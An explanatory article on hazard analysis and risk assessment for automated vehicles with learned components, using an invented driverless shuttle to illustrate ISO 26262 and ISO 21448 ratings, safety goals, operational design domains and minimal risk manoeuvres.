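# Hazard analysis and risk assessment for systems that learn their behaviour from data

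## What the analysis is and how it is carried out

Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) is a safety engineering procedure. Early in a design, engineers list the ways the system could injure people, rate each one, and write down what the system must do or avoid as a result. They revisit the list when the design changes. The car industry has a detailed version, developed for electronics that either work as designed or break. Many vehicles now contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. These components can cause an accident while working exactly as built, and engineers disagree about how much of the procedure still applies to them.

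The ideas were used for decades in aerospace, the process industries and elsewhere before they were applied to cars, according to Schildbach's *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). Nuclear engineers worked out ways to trace a reactor accident back through chains of equipment failures. Chemical engineers contributed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). According to Hawkins's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, HAZOP began with flows of material through a plant and the ways they could depart from plan. In 2011 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adapted IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, for road vehicles as ISO 26262. The second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), is still the latest published edition, though ISO closed a round of comments on a working draft of a new vocabulary part in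 March 2026.

### The terms, on an example

The example here is an invented driverless shuttle that runs a fixed 4 km route through a town at up to 30 km/h. A camera feeds a pedestrian detector, which engineers trained on labelled images. Conventionally programmed software plans the path and controls the brakes. All figures for the shuttle are illustrative.

Suppose vibration wears through the cable between the camera and the computer. The damaged cable is a fault, an abnormal condition that can make a part fail. When the images stop arriving, the detector can no longer detect anything, which is a failure. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and ISO 26262 defines it at the level of the whole vehicle. In this case, the hazard is that the shuttle does not brake for a person in its path. This hurts nobody on an empty street, so engineers combine the hazard with an operating situation in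 which it can do damage, such as a person stepping onto a crossing, and call the combination a hazardous event.

ISO defines harm as "physical injury or damage to the health of persons", so a dented bumper does not count, as Schildbach points out. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The aim is the absence of unreasonable risk, since nobody expects to remove all risk. ISO ties "unreasonable" to "valid societal moral concepts", which makes the threshold a social judgement as well as a technical one. A safety goal is a top-level requirement on the whole vehicle that addresses one or more hazardous events. For the shuttle, one goal would be that it brakes in time for anyone who crosses in front of it.

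A fault does not always create a hazard. For example, a worn camera cable creates none if a second camera covers the same view. A hazard can also arise without a fault, since the shuttle can fail to brake for a person even when every cable, chip and line of code is sound. This second case is more troublesome for a vehicle with a learned detector.

### Describing the system and listing its hazards

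ISO sets a fixed order for the work: define the item (the system under analysis), analyse situations and identify hazards, classify the hazardous events, determine the safety goals, and have the result checked. The definition describes what the vehicle does, including its normal behaviour, its limits, and its interactions with its surroundings, without specifying the hardware. For example, the shuttle might be defined as a vehicle that carries up to twelve passengers, some of them standing, between six stops, keeps to its lane, stops for people and vehicles in its path, and opens its doors only at a standstill. The definition also includes the conditions in which the shuttle is meant to run, called its operational design domain (ODD). The analysis later helps to set these conditions.

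Engineers look for hazards by applying a set of guide words to each function. Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020) used seven in *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*, a study for the US Federal Transit Administration. They cover a function that is lost, does too much, does too little, works intermittently, works in the wrong direction, acts when it should not, or gets stuck. If the shuttle's function "brake for people in the path" is lost, the shuttle does not brake for a person. If the function acts when it should not, the shuttle brakes hard on a clear road. If it gets stuck, the shuttle will not move off again, which is a nuisance at a bus stop and dangerous on a railway crossing.

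The lists get long but reduce to far fewer hazards. Becker and colleagues studied nine driver-assistance systems on a generic 40-foot bus with a trained driver at the wheel. Using HAZOP, they identified 235 malfunctions of 55 functions. They also applied Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts list the commands a controller can give and look for circumstances in which giving or withholding one would be unsafe. They found 476 such cases for 59 commands. Most of the malfunctions and unsafe commands look alike from outside the bus, so the two lists together came down to 18 hazards. Two of these have no counterpart in an ordinary car, and the shuttle would have both: the bus moves while a passenger door is open, and it stops too far from the kerb for people to get off safely.

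Engineers evaluate the item without its internal safety mechanisms, as *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) explains. If the shuttle's designers plan a monitor that stops the vehicle when the camera image freezes, they cannot use it to argue that the hazard is mild. The ratings determine how good the monitor has to be, so relying on it to set them would be circular.

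### Rating the hazardous events

Next, the engineers combine each hazard with different situations. Becker and colleagues defined their situations using 13 categories, including speed, traffic, road surface, lighting and whether passengers were standing. They warn against defining situations too narrowly. "A person crosses outside the school, in rain, at dusk" is rare, and so is each of a hundred similar situations, but together they are common. A team that rated each one separately would give each a low rating because it is rare.

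Every hazardous event then gets three ratings.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

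Each scale also has a class 0, for no injuries, situations too improbable to consider, or events that people can generally control. An event rated 0 on any scale needs no special safety measures.

Exposure, the rating that newcomers most often misread, describes how commonly the vehicle is in a situation, not how often a part fails. For many situations, engineers can look up an exposure class in a catalogue from the German car industry's association, the VDA. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that exposure can be measured by how frequently the situation occurs or by the share of operating time it takes up. The two methods can give different results. A railway crossing on the shuttle's route might occupy ten seconds of a fifteen-minute run, about one per cent of the time, yet the shuttle meets it on every run. Becker and colleagues found the same problem with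 buses. Crossing railway tracks is rare for cars in general but routine for a bus whose route crosses them, and they found no guidance in ISO 26262 on how to rate it.

Controllability is the ability of the driver, the passengers or anyone near the vehicle to avoid harm by reacting in time. For example, Becker and colleagues write that C2 could mean that 90 to 99 per cent of trained drivers would avert the harm, and C3 that fewer than 90 per cent of average drivers would.

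The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least stringent, to D. Events below A get the label QM (quality management), which means ordinary good engineering is enough. The standard assigns levels with a lookup table, which Schildbach reproduces by adding the three class numbers. A sum of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
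|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) reproduces rows of the official scheme, and these agree with the sums. Of the 36 combinations, half are QM, eight are A, six are B, three are C and one is D. Above the QM line, a change of one class on any scale moves the result by one level, so a disagreement over whether people could avert an accident "normally" or only with difficulty can decide how a manufacturer develops the whole function. The class numbers are labels, and the standard does not define an S2 injury as twice as bad as an S1.

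### Two rows for the shuttle

The first hazardous event is that the shuttle does not brake for a person crossing. A vehicle of several tonnes at 30 km/h can kill a pedestrian, so severity is S3. People cross the road on practically every run through a town, so exposure is E4. The simple rule-based program used for comparison in *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for language models that assist with HARA, also starts urban-road situations at E4. No driver can step in, and a pedestrian who trusts the shuttle to stop has perhaps a second to jump clear, so controllability is C3. The three ratings add up to 10, which gives ASIL D.

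In the second event, the shuttle brakes hard without cause while passengers are standing. A fall inside a vehicle can break a hip or a skull, but the victim will probably survive, so the severity is S2. The exposure is E4 because passengers stand on most runs. Many of them are holding a rail and can keep their feet, so the event is normally controllable, which is C2. The sum is 8, which gives ASIL B. Another team could defend a different rating. Becker and colleagues put excessive braking at ASIL C for two of their systems, adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking, on a bus that travels faster than the shuttle.

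For each event that has an ASIL the engineers write a safety goal, and the goal takes over the level. Where one goal answers several events, it takes the highest. The shuttle's two might read:

- The shuttle brakes in time to avoid hitting any person in its path (ASIL D).
- The shuttle does not brake hard enough to throw standing passengers unless a collision threatens (ASIL B).

These goals conflict. Early research that Becker and colleagues cite found that standing passengers without support, facing forward, lost their balance at an average deceleration of about 0.13 g. Stopping from 30 km/h at that rate takes roughly 27 metres. Stopping at 0.5 g takes about 7 metres but knocks standing passengers over. Transit agencies told the same researchers that bus drivers check the interior mirror and brake more gently when people are standing. The shuttle has nobody to do this, so its designers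 must either decide beforehand whose injury to risk or give it a way to detect standing passengers.

An ASIL sets how rigorous the later work must be, including which test techniques and documents the developers need. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes how the level passes from the hazard to the safety goal and then to the requirements below it. For ordinary cars, *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists an airbag that fires by itself as ASIL D, the loss of a rear-view camera or of the brake lights as B, and the loss of both rear lights as A. For hardware, the level also sets a target failure rate, which Schildbach gives as at most 10 dangerous random failures in a billion hours for ASIL D and 100 for B and C. Software has no such target because it does not wear out at random. Its errors come from mistakes in the requirements or the code, and the standard relies on a disciplined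 process to prevent them.

None of the three ratings includes the probability that something goes wrong inside the vehicle. The team assumes that the malfunction happens and rates what follows, and the resulting level determines how hard the developers must work to make the malfunction rare. *Risk Management Core* (2023) remarks that ISO 26262 therefore handles risk only implicitly, using severity, exposure and controllability in place of an estimate of how probable and how bad the harm is. The arrangement works well if developers know how to make the malfunction rare, as they do for a worn cable.

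### How a learned component is made

Engineers build the pedestrian detector from street images in which people have drawn a box around every pedestrian. These labelled images are the training data. The engineers choose a model, here a neural network, which is a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers. It turns the pixels of an image into a set of boxes, each with a confidence score. A training program changes the numbers a little at a time until the model's boxes are close to the ones people drew. The engineers then run the model on labelled images that they kept back from training, and count its mistakes. If these images show 10,000 pedestrians and the detector misses 200, its measured miss rate is 2 per cent. This rate is an average that depends on what the images contain. If 150 of the misses are among 500 pedestrians photographed against a low sun, the detector misses 30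 per cent of people in that light and about half a per cent of everyone else.

A reviewer of the shuttle's braking software can find the line that triggers the brakes below a certain distance, trace it to a written requirement, and correct it without touching the rest. The detector, by contrast, has no line that defines a pedestrian. It learns from examples, which never amount to a full specification. To correct an error, the engineers add images and retrain the model, which shifts the numbers throughout it and can alter its answers in places nobody meant to change. The detector can also go wrong when its surroundings change, even if its code does not. Industry experts told Becker and colleagues that moving a detector from a car to a bus may require retraining, because the sensors are in different positions and view people from another angle. Adjusting the confidence at which a box counts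 as a person only trades one mistake for another, because a low threshold makes the shuttle brake for shadows and a high one makes it miss people. These two mistakes are the two rows of the shuttle's analysis. As a real example, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) sets out a safety case for a learned component in a pedestrian emergency braking system.

### Hazards with nothing broken

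When the detector misses a person against the low sun, the hardware and software may both be working as designed. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, in which a hardware or software fault makes the system depart from its design, and assumes that the design itself is safe. ISO (2022) published a companion standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without such a fault. It addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) in systems that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to understand their surroundings, at every level of driving automation. ISO highlights functions that use machine learning as a particular concern. The standard does not cover airbags or stability control, for which engineers have long-trusted methods.

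The central term is functional insufficiency, a shortcoming that can cause a hazard even though nothing is broken. The insufficiency may be in the specification, as in ISO's example of a vehicle that cannot handle an unusual road sign because the requirements left it out. It may also be in the performance, as when a sensor's range is too short. An insufficiency can remain in a vehicle for years without consequence until a triggering condition, some specific circumstance in the scene, leads to hazardous behaviour. In another ISO example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the motorway. The tendency to misclassify is the insufficiency, and whatever made this particular sign look like a vehicle is the triggering condition.

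Both of the shuttle's rows can arise in this way. Low sun on an eastbound stretch in October triggers the detector's weakness against glare, the planning software receives no box, and the shuttle drives on towards a person. A life-size poster of a runner at a bus stop triggers the detector's weakness with flat pictures, and the shuttle brakes hard although nobody is there. A second sensor, such as a laser scanner, may prevent the harm, because the camera's weakness then causes harm only when the same scene also triggers a weakness in the scanner.

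The analysis also covers people's behaviour. ISO includes two kinds of misuse that the makers could reasonably foresee. The first may directly trigger hazardous behaviour by the system, as when somebody switches on a motorway function in a town. The second makes injuries worse in a crash without triggering the hazard, as when a passenger unbuckles a seat belt.

The shuttle with the broken cable and the shuttle with the sun in its camera outwardly behave the same way, so the hazard is identical and the ratings largely carry over. *Risk Management Core* notes that ISO 21448 mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be classed as systematic faults, which come from errors in design, but keeps them separate because engineers must remedy them differently. Careful coding and redundant processors don't help with glare, but a better camera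 might, or a rule that keeps the shuttle off the eastbound stretch at certain hours. ISO 21448 also requires the team to specify an acceptance criterion for the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the measures. The criterion might be a maximum of one accident in a given number of kilometres. The team then sets a validation target that testing must meet to support it.

### Known and unknown scenarios

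Engineers can only rate hazards they have thought of, so ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios a vehicle may meet into four numbered areas, according to whether the scenario is known and whether it is hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: an adult crosses at a marked crossing in daylight, and the shuttle stops | Area 2: a person crosses against low sun, and tests show that the detector often misses them |
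| Unknown | Area 4: a scene nobody foresaw, which the shuttle would handle | Area 3: a scene nobody foresaw, in which the shuttle would hit someone |

Area 3 has no example in the table because it covers unknown hazardous scenarios, and any scenario written down there would be known and so belong in area 2. Khatun, Wagner and colleagues, in *Conceptual Approaches to Identify the Hazardous Scenarios in Safety Analysis* (2025), treat area 3 as the most critical of the four for automated driving. The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3. For a known hazardous scenario, engineers change the vehicle or where and when it drives, then test whether the change helped. They have to find an unknown one first, and Khatun and colleagues suggest starting from known hazardous scenarios in simulation and varying their parameters. For the shuttle, that would mean varying the height of the sun, the colour of the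 coat and the wetness of the road in the low-sun crossing until the detector fails under conditions nobody had considered.

Long drives on real roads reveal other cases. The team can't be sure when it has found them all, because a month without surprises could mean that area 3 is empty or that its scenarios occur only once a year. ISO asks for an evaluation of the residual risk from unknown scenarios before release. The 2022 edition added a clause on monitoring the vehicle in operation, when driving in the town starts to reveal cases that the team did not think of.

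## How the analysis and the design set the operating conditions

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers design a driving system. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, use the definition from SAE International, an engineering association. This definition covers weather, geography, time of day, and features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. A first draft of the ODD might allow the shuttle to run its 4 km route from 6 a.m. to 11 p.m., at up to 30 km/h, in any weather except snow and ice. As before, the shuttle's figures are illustrative.

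The conditions where a vehicle will run can differ from those in its operational design domain (ODD). HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023) therefore has a separate term for them, the target operating domain, and proposes that developers define both. If a shuttle's ODD excludes snow and the town where it will run has snow on ten days a year, the operator can see by comparing the two descriptions that on those days the shuttle must either stay in the depot or drive in conditions it was not designed for.

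Engineers do not agree on what an ODD describes. Osborne and Hawkins collected six definitions in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*. One covers everything a vehicle can be exposed to on the road, while another covers only the domain in which it can operate safely. Heavy rain belongs in the shuttle's ODD under the broader definition because it rains in the town, but under the narrower one only if the shuttle can cope with it. SAE's wording falls somewhere in between, since it would include heavy rain if engineers designed the shuttle to handle it, even if they did not succeed.

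### Why neither can be finished first

The hazard analysis needs an ODD, because the ODD determines which situations the engineers consider. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020) describes a procedure in which experts take the ODD from the item definition, combine it with the ways the vehicle could malfunction, and write out the resulting hazardous scenarios. The analysis used 14 operating scenarios, which differed in features such as speed, traffic and the layout of the hard shoulder.

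Exposure also depends on the ODD. A shuttle whose last run leaves at four in the afternoon hardly ever drives in the dark. If service runs until eleven at night, a shuttle in northern Europe spends about half its running time in darkness in December, and a person crossing in the dark becomes an everyday situation.

The ODD in turn depends on the analysis, which reveals conditions the design cannot handle. Hawkins describes two kinds of limit in *Defining the operating environment*. A vehicle may be unable to perceive its surroundings well enough, as when bright, low sun shines into a camera, or unable to act reliably, as when water or ice lengthens its stopping distance. Both limits depend on the cameras, tyres and training images, which the engineers have usually not chosen when they write the first ODD.

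The first version of the ODD is a draft, and Osborne and Hawkins advise keeping it coarse. It might mention only "moisture". The engineers may later need to specify rainfall, standing water or drops on the lens, depending on which of these affects the vehicle they build. But a description can stay too coarse for too long. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, for which "people" is an inadequate entry because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety.

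The work therefore runs in a loop:

1. Draft an ODD and a design.
2. Run the hazard analysis on them.
3. Compare the remaining risk with what counts as acceptable.
4. Where the risk is too high, change the design, restrict the ODD or add a safeguard.
5. Run the analysis again, because the remedy has changed the system.

Osborne and Hawkins draw the loop as a spiral, in which each design decision, such as the choice of a sensor, starts another turn. Graubohm and Maurer (2024), in *Besondere Anforderungen des automatisierten Fahrens an den Entwurf* (roughly, the special demands of automated driving on design), write that safety analysis can force developers to revise any functional requirement already documented. Developers can reduce some of the risk by changing what the vehicle does or where it drives. Graubohm and Maurer want the remaining risk disclosed during design, so that the public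 can debate how much is acceptable.

### First pass: heavy rain at night

The shuttle's safety goal is to brake in time for any person in its path. At speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*, it travels *vt* before the brakes act and *v*²/(2*a*) while braking. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 4 m/s², it stops from 30 km/h in about 13 m (4.2 m before the brakes act and 8.7 m of braking) and from 20 km/h in about 7 m. Braking this hard can throw standing passengers off balance, so the planning software must reserve hard braking for emergencies.

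Suppose that in tests the detector reliably finds pedestrians 40 m away in daylight but only 10 m away in heavy rain at night. At 30 km/h, the shuttle would cover 4 m of those 10 m before braking and would hit the person at about 17 km/h. The engineers judge this risk unacceptable and compare three remedies.

| Remedy | Effect if it works | Cost | What to analyse next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit speed to 20 km/h in heavy rain at night | The shuttle stops with 3 m to spare | A run takes about four minutes longer | The shuttle fails to slow down, or drivers behind it overtake at a crossing |
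| Add a thermal camera | The shuttle detects people further away and keeps its speed | Equipment, new training images and more tests | Wet clothing hides body heat, or false alarms cause hard braking |
| Exclude heavy rain at night from the ODD | The shuttle does not meet people in these conditions | No service on wet nights | A downpour starts in the middle of a run |

These remedies reduce the residual risk, but none of them lowers the safety goal's ASIL, because people also cross in front of the shuttle on dry days.

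The engineers choose the speed limit because it needs no new hardware and keeps the service running. They then check their braking assumption, since the road will be wet. If the shuttle can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs about 8 m to stop from 20 km/h, which still leaves 2 m. From 30 km/h it would need nearly 16 m.

### Second pass: recognising the rain

The speed limit gives the shuttle a new function: to recognise heavy rain at night and slow down. The engineers apply the guide words to this function. If it is lost, the shuttle drives at 30 km/h with a detection range of 10 m, and the original hazard returns. If it acts late, the hazard returns for the duration of the delay.

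Often a vehicle cannot measure the condition named in its ODD and has to use a substitute. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car whose ODD sets a maximum rain intensity. The car uses the sensor for its automatic wipers and treats the switch to rapid wiping as the limit. They accept this because the wipers switch to rapid before the rain reaches the permitted maximum. If the shuttle's designers copy the idea, the shuttle will sometimes crawl through rain it could have handled at full speed.

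A boundary can also be vague. Another example from Hawkins and colleagues is a farm robot that is allowed to work in rain but not in snow, and is outdoors when rain turns to sleet and then to snow. Readings may also hover around the limit. On a gusty night, the shuttle could cross its rain threshold every few seconds, speeding up and slowing down each time. Hawkins and colleagues suggest treating the vehicle as outside its limits for some minimum period, which for the shuttle might be ten minutes after the last reading of heavy rain.

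Even a perfect rain sensor would miss some dangerous conditions, because the danger comes from the detector's short range, and rain is only one cause of that. Spray from a lorry or dirt on the lens could shorten the range just as much when it isn't raining.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) treats a wrong judgement about the ODD as a separate source of hazard. Its example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel in suitable conditions. If the car wrongly classes conditions as suitable, drivers let go while they still need to steer. The hazard analysis rated unintended activation QM, with severity S2 and controllability C2. A separate analysis of functional insufficiencies gave the same severity and controllability, and the paper then adds a requirement for diverse sensing to keep the car within its ODD.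 The paper assumes that the residual risk was too high but does not measure it, so the example shows how a function rated QM could need more safety work without establishing that this one does.

### Third pass: where to stop

If the rain gets so heavy that the detector finds people only when they are within 6 m, even 20 km/h is too fast, so the shuttle is outside its ODD and has to end the trip. SAE calls the result a minimal risk condition, a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a vehicle cannot or should not continue. The manoeuvre that leads to it is a minimal risk manoeuvre. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons for such a manoeuvre, including fog banks, flash ice, a failed power supply and passengers who interfere with the vehicle.

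The engineers now also have to analyse the simplest manoeuvre, which is to brake in the lane. A car behind may run into the shuttle, the shuttle may stop on the railway crossing, or passengers may climb out into traffic in the dark. Brettin and colleagues describe an earlier simulation in which a remotely driven vehicle lost its connection on a town road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. The researchers varied the braking and the reaction time of the vehicle behind, and concluded that under their assumptions this fallback could be unsafe. "Minimal risk" therefore means the least risk available at that moment, which may still be unacceptable.

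The shuttle would do better to keep moving slowly. At 10 km/h it stops in less than 3 m, well within the 6 m the detector still covers. With six stops spread evenly along 4 km, the next one is at most about 800 m away, or five minutes at that speed. Hawkins and colleagues call such a restricted set of conditions a reduced operating domain. In their example, a passenger shuttle loses its long-range sensors and drives slowly to a safe place using the short-range ones. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions, so that the response can suit the vehicle's state. The shuttle's engineers might rank the next bus stop first, then the roadside, and then the lane if the camera goes completely blind. They would also add a rule that the shuttle enters the railway crossing only if it can clear it.

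Brettin and colleagues use this reasoning to test the ODD, which should include only conditions from which the vehicle can reach an adequate minimal risk condition. They apply the test to a vehicle that arrives at a construction site outside its ODD and calls a remote operator to guide it through. If the connection then fails, the operator loses control and the automated system is in a place it was not designed for, so neither can be relied on to bring the vehicle to a suitable stop. By this test, the shuttle's engineers would have to reconsider any narrow underpass on the route where a stopped shuttle would be hidden from the traffic behind.

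Handing control to a person is a remedy only if the person has time to take it. Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that drivers who take over an automated car need around 35 seconds to stabilise its steering. The shuttle has no driver on board, and at 30 km/h it would travel about 290 m in that time.

Restarting after a stop creates hazards of its own. According to Kröger and Brettin, European Union rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. They found no detailed rules for returning to traffic, and none at all for removing a vehicle whose fault persists. Their paper concerns private cars, but the shuttle's operator would face much the same difficulty. A remote employee, perhaps responsible for several vehicles, has to assess the street through cameras that may be as wet as the one that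 caused the stop. If that person restarts the shuttle too early, it begins driving itself outside its ODD, a transition that Hawkins and colleagues say should never happen.

### Narrowing the ODD on paper

A sceptic could object that the loop makes it too easy to reach an acceptable result. The manufacturer defines the ODD, as the industry consortium AVSC (2020) notes in its *Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain*, and can keep excluding difficult conditions until the remaining risk looks small. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) estimates risk by multiplying the probability of a crash by its consequences and by the exposure, then adding up the results over all scenarios within the ODD. If the shuttle's engineers exclude heavy rain at night, the total no longer includes that risk, whether or not the shuttle stays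 out of the rain.

The opposite abuse is to claim too large an ODD. *System, device and method of identifying and updating the operational design domain*, a patent filing by Lee, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), describes a common practice in which a company chooses an area for business reasons, tests there with a safety driver, and then claims the whole area as its ODD however often the driver had to intervene. Inventors have a motive to make existing practice look bad, but the definition of an ODD doesn't rule this practice out.

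When a manufacturer excludes a condition, it makes a claim about the vehicle that it has to support. Hawkins asks developers to show that the vehicle operates safely in the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. In SACE, the safety argument has one branch for operation inside the defined conditions and another for operation outside them. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) calls it unrealistic to assume that an autonomous system will always stay within its intended domain. If the manufacturer excludes heavy rain at night, the engineers therefore still have to deal with rain, but by working on the rain sensor and the emergency stop instead of the detector.

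Every exclusion also adds a boundary that the vehicle must recognise, which is hard when the boundary has many gaps. Hawkins and colleagues mention a system for finding tumours in medical images that, because of the available training data, is usable only for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85. A patient's age is easy to look up, but a pedestrian's next move is not. An ODD for the shuttle that required pedestrians to behave predictably would reduce the assessed risk considerably but not the actual risk, because no sensor can tell in time that a child is about to run.

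The reply therefore works for conditions that the vehicle can detect early enough to act on. An outsider can also check whether the shuttle follows the restriction in these conditions. If heavy rain falls during 2 per cent of the shuttle's day and night service, that is about 120 hours a year, some of them after dark. The operator's records should show the shuttle slowing down or stopping when it rains heavily after dark. If they don't, the shuttle is not following the documented restriction.

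Osborne and Hawkins argue that an ODD should be described only in as much detail as necessary, but that the safety analysis should always be complete. They dispute a common view, put forward by other researchers, that the ODD's main purpose is to limit the analysis to what is necessary. No team can list every scenario on an open street, so completeness is an aspiration, but the principle stops engineers from ignoring a hazard merely because they have excluded it from the ODD.

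### Deriving the ODD from measured risk

A more ambitious answer is to calculate the ODD from test results. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) framework for driver-automation integrated systems* (2020), a thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found no clear standard or systematic process for determining one, and proposed a framework based on risk. The method of Lee and colleagues is more explicit. A company starts with a proposed map and range of weather, which it may still choose for business reasons. It surveys the roads to find out which objects a vehicle will meet there and how often, then tests the driving system on recorded or simulated data from each stretch in each kind of weather. The risk is a sum over the types of object *i*:

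Risk = Σ (severity × exposure × likelihood of failure)*ᵢ*

Severity is the expected loss, usually in money, if the system reacts wrongly to the object. Exposure is how often the vehicle encounters the object. The likelihood of failure, which the automotive ratings leave out, comes from the tests. The company adds up the risk along each route and includes in the operational design domain (ODD) only the combinations of route and weather whose total risk stays below a threshold.

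Suppose that the shuttle meets a pedestrian on every second run past the school, that failing to react to one costs 2 million on average, and that the risk threshold is 1 per run. In clear weather the system fails once in 10 million encounters, which gives a risk of 0.1. In heavy rain at night it fails once in 100,000, and the risk is 10. Beside a factory wall, where people are a hundred times rarer, the same failure rate in the rain gives a risk of only 0.1. The factory stretch alone would pass in heavy rain, but the shuttle's fixed route also goes past the school, so the whole route fails. The engineers must improve the detector, slow the shuttle down or keep it off the road in such weather.

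The method lets test results overrule a map drawn by the sales department, and the company can repeat the calculation when it has new data. Some of the sceptic's objection still applies. Lee and colleagues allow business strategy to determine severity, and the threshold reflects the risk tolerance of whoever manages the project. The sum omits any object that nobody thought to include and gives little weight to rare encounters. Lee and colleagues observe that a system with poor pedestrian detection could stay below the threshold on divided highways, where pedestrians are scarce. The total may be low there, but the system could still fail to detect a driver standing beside a broken-down car.

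A single number can also mislead because it may not reflect how severe failures are. *When and How Severely* (2026) measures how much degradation a learned driving model tolerates in each type of scenario before its error exceeds a limit, and separately how often the resulting changes are severe. The thresholds for responding to a stop signal and passing another vehicle were similar, but failures at stop signals were severe much more often. An ODD that recorded only the thresholds would treat the two alike. The paper proposes recording both values for each scenario so that the vehicle can respond more cautiously where failure would do more harm.

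### Other machines and a growing ODD

A description of a farm machine's operating conditions has to cover its work as well as its driving. A combine harvester drives and threshes at the same time, and the harvest largely determines its speed and path. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) starts from a six-layer model that German car researchers use to describe traffic scenes: the road, its infrastructure, temporary changes, moving objects, the environment and digital information. It adds a seventh layer for the work process. Engineers derive both an ODD and a set of scenarios from the intended use, then check each against the other and correct them until they are complete and consistent. For example, if a scenario includes crops tall enough to hide a deer but the ODD has no entry for crop height, the engineers have to change one of the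 two.

This loop catches omissions and contradictions, but engineers still need the hazard analysis and tests to establish that the harvester will detect the deer. Felske and colleagues demonstrate the framework on constructed examples, so it is not yet clear how well it handles the variety of real farms. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) adapts SACE for a similarly early stage, applying it to trains that exist only as concepts so that developers can judge whether a system is feasible before they invest heavily in it.

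The shuttle's ODD shrank with each pass, but a company can also start with a small ODD and expand it, as Waymo (2020) described doing with its driverless taxis in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*. In a new place or new conditions, people first drove the cars. The cars then drove themselves with a trained operator on board, and Waymo removed the operator only when it judged the system ready for those conditions. By September 2020, its cars had driven themselves more than 20 million miles on public roads, including 74,000 miles without an operator on board.

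Waymo divided its safety work into three layers. The hardware layer included redundant brakes and steering. The behavioural layer covered the driving software, and work on it began with a hazard analysis, followed by tests on chosen scenarios and large simulated deployments. The operations layer covered the people and procedures around the fleet, including remote staff who could send guidance to a car. On the shuttle, the worn camera cable would fall under hardware, the low-sun weakness under behaviour, and the decision to keep the vehicle in the depot on a stormy night under operations.

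Waymo said it decided on readiness separately for each combination of ODD, use and vehicle, so approval for a dry suburb did not carry over to a rainy city centre. It described the final step as combining the results from all the layers with "careful safety and engineering judgment".

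## Describing the operating conditions exactly

A passenger would understand "town streets in fair weather", but a test engineer could not check it, because it is unclear whether drizzle counts as fair weather or whether the lane behind the supermarket counts as a street. Engineers make such a phrase checkable by breaking it into attributes, such as rainfall and road type, giving each a unit and a permitted range, and writing down where one attribute limits another.

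Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, describes operating conditions with statements that each compare an attribute with a value, such as "speed < 60 km/h". Each statement is true or false at a particular time and place. "Rainfall < 25 mm/h" can be true at the shuttle's depot and false at the school two kilometres away, so the engineers also have to decide where to measure. Shakeri distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD), which can contain infinitely many situations, from its specification, which is a finite list of statements.

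### A common vocabulary and an ODD for the shuttle

The 2023 standard ISO 34503 lists attributes for describing operating conditions, grouped into scenery (whatever stays in one place, such as roads and traffic lights), environmental conditions (weather, light and radio connections) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). Each class is divided into finer attributes, and developers may add their own if they say how to measure them.

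Listing a broad attribute in an ODD includes every condition under that attribute. An ODD that lists "rainfall" without a limit therefore includes cloudbursts, so a vehicle built for light rain needs an explicit limit of 2.5 mm/h. Likewise, everything inside a listed zone belongs to the ODD unless the developers exclude it.

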